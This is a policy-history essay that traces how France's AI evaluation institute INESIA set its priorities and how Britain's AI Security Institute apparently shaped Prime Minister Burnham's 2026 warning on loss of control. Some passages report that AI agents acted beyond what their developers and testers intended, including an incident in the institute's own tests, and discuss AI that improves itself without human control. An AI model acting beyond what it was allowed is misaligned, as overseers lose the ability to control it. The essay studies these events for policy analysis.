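France is the most useful of the three, because national security officials help to run its institute. The government launched the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which acts for the prime minister, steers it with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. If officials who work on weapons threats come to prioritise catastrophic risk without the influence of the AI safety community, that should be visible in INESIA's priorities.

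To some extent they do. The French government's founding announcement, which appears in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, gave the institute three tasks, the first of which was to analyse systemic risks to national security. The secretariat (SGDSN) already had relevant interests. It had a unit for non-proliferation, science and technology, according to its report on 2024, and it oversees France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, one of the institute's four members. In a paper on the risks of AI, ANSSI observed that AI reduces the expertise some attacks require, and that this was already visible in phishing and the writing of malicious code. British testers use uplift studies to look for the same effect in other fields, but a cyber agency could have noticed it from its own casework.

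The institute's first detailed plan came about a year after the launch. According to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026), it contains eleven projects for 2026 and 2027:

- four support regulators, for example with a reference library for evaluating detectors of AI-made content, and with methods for testing the security of AI products;
- three concern systemic risks, of which one is to measure those risks independently of the companies, one is to evaluate AI agents, and one is to strengthen France's place among the institutes;
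- the remaining four cover performance, reliability and shared tools.

LeMagIT discussed offensive hacking and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats in connection with the plan to measure systemic risks. It wrote that people now generally have to rely on what the companies say about these threats. The reporter, rather than the institute, may have chosen the examples, so they are only moderate evidence that French officials intend to test whether AI models can help with weapons. The article doesn't mention loss of control, although the project on agents could easily lead to work on it.

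Catastrophic risk therefore gets two projects out of eleven, or three if international work counts, which is a small share for an institute that the security secretariat helps to run. The economy ministry probably explains part of this, and the institute's members explain more. France created the institute by joining existing bodies (Campus France, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025), and each brought its own speciality. The national testing laboratory, LNE, had evaluated AI for more than 15 years and, by its own account, had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems (LNE, 2025). Performance and reliability became one of the institute's three tasks. Another member, PEReN, was a state unit with expertise in digital regulation, and support for regulators became another task.

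So French staff seem to have brought priorities with them, but different ones from Christiano's or Krueger's. This is good evidence for a general version of the recruits explanation, in which an institute tends to do what its people already know how to do. It doesn't show that the staff overruled anyone, because ministers picked the four bodies and could predict what a testing laboratory's staff would want to test.

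The ministers talked mostly about trust. Indiplomacy quoted Clara Chappaz, who announced the institute, as saying it would help people "to use AI in confidence". *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a government document, mentions the institute at the end of a passage about helping teachers and involving trade unions. Anne Le Hénanff, the responsible minister when the institute published its plan, also spoke of trustworthy AI. The plan kept the three tasks of January 2025 as its main strands. This continuity is only weak evidence that staff set the agenda, since the new minister apparently wanted the same thing as the old one.

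France's leaders later gave more attention to security. In October 2026 President Macron devoted a defence council to AI, and his office described AI as a strategic field on a level with space and with nuclear weapons and energy, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*. The SGDSN prepares these councils, but the institute had published its plan months earlier, so the October council can't explain the two projects on systemic risk.

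### Copying, money and missing cases

Governments that had all seen ChatGPT built quite different institutes. This rules out the simplest common-cause explanation, that any government reacting to ChatGPT would prioritise weapons and loss of control. The news may still have affected the American and British governments differently from others, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American and DeepMind is based in London. The comparison also shows that testing AI doesn't inevitably lead an institute to focus on catastrophic risk, since France's testing laboratory had evaluated AI for 15 years without doing so.

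France may have borrowed some of its priorities from abroad, which complicates the French evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, because Francis Galton objected in 1889 that societies with similar customs may have copied one another. According to LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025), France founded its institute partly to keep a promise it had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The term "systemic risk" also appears in the European Union's AI Act, which the institute helps to put into practice. Bruno Sportisse heads Inria, a computer science institute that is another member of the French institute. He told a reporter in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* that few experts had foreseen how fast systemic risks would grow. He pointed to Bengio's international report, which Britain's institute coordinates, when the reporter asked how to judge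 a model. The safety community may thus have reached French officials through documents instead of recruits.

Differences between institutes are more informative than similarities, because imitation is less able to explain them. METI named the British and American institutes as partners when it announced Japan's institute, but Japan didn't adopt their list of dangers.

Money might explain some of those differences, since dangerous-capability tests take thousands of hours to build. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). That is less than a quarter of what Britain's institute had for 2025/26 alone. But the American institute had only about $10 million a year and tested for biological and cyber threats anyway. It could share tests with the British, and it had access to models before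 their release, which the newer institutes may have lacked. Sportisse said that Inria needed closer relations with the companies and had to earn them with credible science. An institute without early access to models can still audit a hiring program or build a deepfake detector, so it may well start there whatever its staff believe.

The largest difficulty is that countries with different leaders also have different staff, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Four yes-or-no differences allow 16 combinations: whether the leader feared catastrophe, whether the recruits came from the safety community, whether the budget was large, and whether companies granted early access. Five countries can cover at most five of them. It would be especially helpful to have a government indifferent to catastrophe that hired a team like Hogarth's, or a prime minister as worried as Sunak who hired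 only statisticians and auditors. France is closest to the second, but its ministers were talking about confidence, not extinction.

The French example at least makes it less likely that Britain took an interest in weapons and hacking only because of the safety community. Loss of control, by contrast, was in Britain's founding paper and, as "evasion of human control", in Biden's order, but not in METI's tasks, the French founding announcement or India's themes. The governments that listed it were the ones with safety researchers close at hand, and also the ones whose leaders had met the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and Anthropic in May 2023.

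## Have the institutes changed what leaders believe?

When Sunak met the company heads in May 2023, Britain had no institute to brief him. By 2025 it had one with two years of test results, and a member of the institute's senior staff had taken a job in Downing Street. The people who do the testing could now influence the leaders who pay for it. The main evidence that they have is Andy Burnham's warning to Parliament on 30 November 2026 that AI could outrun human control, which came a day after the institute's directors had written to him with the same message.

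### An adviser with two jobs

In August 2025 Keir Starmer made Jade Leung, the institute's technology chief, his adviser on AI. She replaced Matt Clifford, who had left for personal reasons, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). She kept her institute post, split her time between the two offices, and reported directly to Starmer and Peter Kyle. The same month, Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, became interim head of AI at DSIT, responsible for both the institute and "AI opportunities", according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

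Leung had the chance to change Starmer's mind, but the government described a job that was mostly about growth. Its notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), gave her the task of helping Britain "unlock the benefits" and prepare for the effects of "transformative AI", a phrase common in the safety community for AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The notice didn't mention weapons or loss of control.

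Leung's work seems to have followed the job description. When she stepped down, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres, according to the Cabinet Office. Both were ministers' projects. On this evidence, Starmer's priorities shaped Leung's work at least as much as she changed his beliefs.

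Her two titles lent the institute's findings some of the prime minister's authority. In December 2025 she praised its Frontier AI Trends Report under both titles in a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Five months later she told the New York Times, in the report that The Star carried, that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her up at night. She may have told Starmer the same thing in private, but no reply from him has been published.

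### Burnham's first week

Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026. He had said little about AI, according to *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. His declared priorities were the cost of living, more power for Britain's regions, and social care, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026).

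On his first day, Burnham let Narayan attend Cabinet, which no British AI minister had done before. He told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to do this, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported. He didn't say who persuaded him. They were probably people around him before he took office, since institute staff would have had little time to reach him by his first day.

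Two days later the government announced in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that responsibility for AI strategy and for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. On 24 July it launched an AI taskforce under Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. The taskforce and the institute would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses No 10.

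The institute's staff now worked in Burnham's own organisation, but he didn't give their warnings as the reason. In the press release for the taskforce, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, his government talked about growth and better public services, cited the vaccine taskforce as its model, and mentioned the institute in one sentence. Sunak's ministers had begun with almost the same priorities in April 2023.

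The institute's leadership is also unlikely to have designed the reorganisation. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and that Clifford called the decision "a big mistake". But they were objecting to the abolition of DSIT, and may have been happy for the institute to move closer to the prime minister.

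### A guarded answer in September

On 7 September Narayan told Parliament about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had gone beyond what OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute intended. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, said that people had given the agents a task and left them to work for hours or days, and that the agents alone had decided how to do it.

He also cited the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute had earlier estimated eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every five months means growing about 5.3-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the earlier rate. Narayan argued that people's ability to understand, secure and control AI had to advance as fast as the models. So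 the responsible minister was already using the institute's numbers and sharing its concern about control twelve weeks before the prime minister's warning.

Burnham was more reserved. At Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also be "the source of solutions to keeping us safer", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Earlier that day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, in response to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned with a similar warning. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham to call for a treaty.

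By then Burnham could have heard about the agents, the test results and the researchers' fears, and Leung was still his adviser, yet Burnham said nothing alarming in public. He may have been more worried than he sounded, because a prime minister answering an opponent has little time and good reason to be careful.

Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to Vallance's taskforce, which had been set up for growth. On 22 October Burnham was still looking for her successor in No 10, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. The new adviser would prepare for AI's effects on jobs and advise on frontier AI. If the institute changed Burnham's mind that autumn, it probably did so without an insider in No 10.

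### Four days in November

On Friday 27 November someone attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, and officials took services offline. On Saturday Burnham called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The institute's directors wrote him a four-page letter dated Sunday, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). On Monday Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs who question the prime minister, and Downing Street published it in full that afternoon.

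Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked the question that led Burnham to read from the letter, and published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The table compares the directors' wording with Burnham's own, either in the committee or in 10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

| Subject | The institute's directors | Burnham |
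|---|---|---|
| AI that builds AI | Companies already use AI in building new models; whether it could manage "without any human involvement" is "highly uncertain" | AI is advancing towards "systems that could build themselves without human control" |
| Control | AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" | "humans must always retain control over AI systems" |
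| Harm | "potentially significant consequences for harm" | AI could become a technology "that creates significant harm" |
| Safeguards | "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks |
| Confidence | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |

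In September Burnham had spoken of national security in general. Now he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, a possibility the safety community had feared for many years. He presented the central sentence as the institute's conclusion and read out its caveat too, which is about as close as a politician comes to saying in public that his officials changed his mind.

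Burnham was less cautious in his own words, though he also told the MPs that it was not "all doom". Some of the dramatic language seems to have come from Downing Street. Five days before his office put the "line in the sand" in a headline about AI, it had described him as drawing one against the misuse of non-disclosure agreements. News reports disagree about who said that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, attributes the phrase to the institute's letter, while the Associated Press (2026) attributes it to Burnham.

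### What had Burnham decided before the letter?

Some of what Burnham announced that Monday can't have come from a letter written on Sunday. Byrne began his question by noting that Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Budget had already allocated £500 million for testing frontier AI and for defences against cyber-attack. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that Burnham also told MPs the King would hold a session on AI principles at the palace that Friday. Palace events like this usually take more than four days to arrange.

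Burnham could have heard the institute's view well before Sunday, since his office referred to conversations with the institute "over recent days". The letter may have put in writing what it had already told him. Nobody has revealed whether the directors decided to write the letter or Burnham asked them to. A prime minister about to make a large announcement has an obvious use for an expert letter he can read aloud, and Burnham asked the institute to publish this one.

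The authors also had their own interests. Burnham wants the institute to draft new international standards and offer its testing to other countries, so the institute gains work and standing if he takes the danger seriously. That doesn't make the warning wrong, and they attached a large caveat that people mainly after money would have had reason to leave out.

### What else could have persuaded him?

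The attack on the DWP probably explains the timing best. Burnham told MPs that its "speed and nature" pointed to AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 30 November). He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker 2026) reported that two days later Narayan was advising people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks. But a criminal or a foreign state that uses AI to break into a computer is still in control of the AI. The attack was a good reason to spend money on cyber-security, but it gave Burnham no particular reason to worry about models that build their successors, so somebody else must have given him that idea.

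Amodei and Hassabis could have done so on the Saturday. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham pressed both men on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace, and what governments should do. They were better placed than the institute to answer because their companies were using AI to build AI. The institute doesn't train frontier models, so its directors must have relied heavily on the companies for evidence on this point. The institute's own figures on cyber tasks measure what a model can do once a company has trained it.

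So the companies may have influenced Burnham both by telephone and through his own officials. Either way, he had good reason to quote the officials, since a warning from civil servants sounds more disinterested than one from a chief executive. Amodei welcomed Burnham's proposal and said no company or country could do this alone, according to Omni's Swedish summary, *Burnham manar till global uppslutning mot AI-hot*.

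The summer's incidents with AI agents are closer to the subject of the letter, because the agents did things that nobody had told them to do. But they had been reported well before 9 September, when Burnham gave his guarded answer. News of them probably reached him slowly, through Narayan, whom he credited in November with raising everyone's understanding "far beyond where it was just a few months ago". Narayan had taken part of his account from the institute, which had reported an incident in its own tests. The institute caused and investigated that incident and then explained it to a minister, so it is hard to classify the incident as a separate influence.

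The company researchers' warnings seem to have mattered less. Hubinger and Coxon wrote about the death of everyone on Earth, but Burnham spoke of "significant harm", nearly the directors' phrase. The researchers' warnings may still have made a moderate letter from his own officials easier to believe.

MPs can also claim to have influenced Burnham. Byrne wrote that many of the principles Burnham announced were in a report Byrne's committee had published two weeks earlier. The committee had been trying to reach the institute since July, and on 7 September it complained to de Zoete that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed until that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The institute doesn't seem to have made lobbying Parliament a priority.

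I can't divide the credit exactly among these influences from the dates. My rough judgement is that the attack made Burnham speak when he did, though he had already chosen to speak at the G20. I think the institute is the most likely source of his particular fear, and the companies are nearly as likely.

### Why a testing body wasn't enough for Trump

Donald Trump also had an institute that tested frontier models. In September 2026 he wrote on social media that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States already had one. The Associated Press contrasted his position with Burnham's and attributed Trump's to the race with China, which he had made a top priority for security and the economy.

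The American institute had tested models from many of the same companies for help with weapons and hacking, so Trump's officials had access to broadly similar evidence. But the institute couldn't keep a director, and none of its staff had a job like Leung's. Perhaps nobody showed Trump its findings, or perhaps somebody did and he drew a different conclusion. A test can convince a president that a model helps hackers, but he may then decide that America needs the best such model before China gets it.

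Trump's example also makes Burnham's harder to interpret. Burnham may have listened to his institute because he already favoured rules and international agreements, as many Labour politicians do. A leader with that outlook who reads a letter about losing control of AI will tend to propose a treaty or a compact.

### Was 2023 already a loop?

Henry de Zoete, who signed the letter to Burnham as the institute's director, had led the work to set it up when he was Sunak's adviser. According to his government biography, he also helped to lead Britain's negotiations for the Seoul summit. The most prominent case of the institute's staff persuading a prime minister therefore involves a man who had carried out Sunak's wishes and may have brought some of Sunak's priorities with him.

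Ilott and Clifford had also worked on both the political side and the institute side, and Leung had gone from the institute to No 10 and back. As more people move between the two, it makes less sense to ask whether leaders or staff set the priorities.

Burnham's tone changed over the 82 days between Prime Minister's Questions and the Liaison Committee. Sunak had about four months between Hogarth's arrival in late June 2023 and the Royal Society speech in October, and the taskforce's researchers worked for him for part of that time. If an institute can help change a prime minister's tone in under three months, the taskforce could easily have affected how Sunak described loss of control that October, and through that the remit the government wrote for the institute a week later.

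It can't have affected Sunak in May, when it had no chair. His own recollection suggests that the companies influenced him that month. He told the New York Times that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had described AI's abilities as accelerating, with large consequences for government, jobs and national security, and that the pace was "surprising even to them". He was working for Anthropic by then. But Burnham also called two of the three men before giving his warning, and planned to speak to the third.

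The events of November 2026 are unusually well documented, with a dated letter, a transcript and a press release listing the prime minister's calls, but these documents don't show whether the institute or the companies convinced him. The record for 2023 has nothing comparable. Nobody has published a letter from Hogarth's taskforce to Sunak, but the taskforce's director had just come from Sunak's private office and may not have needed to write one.
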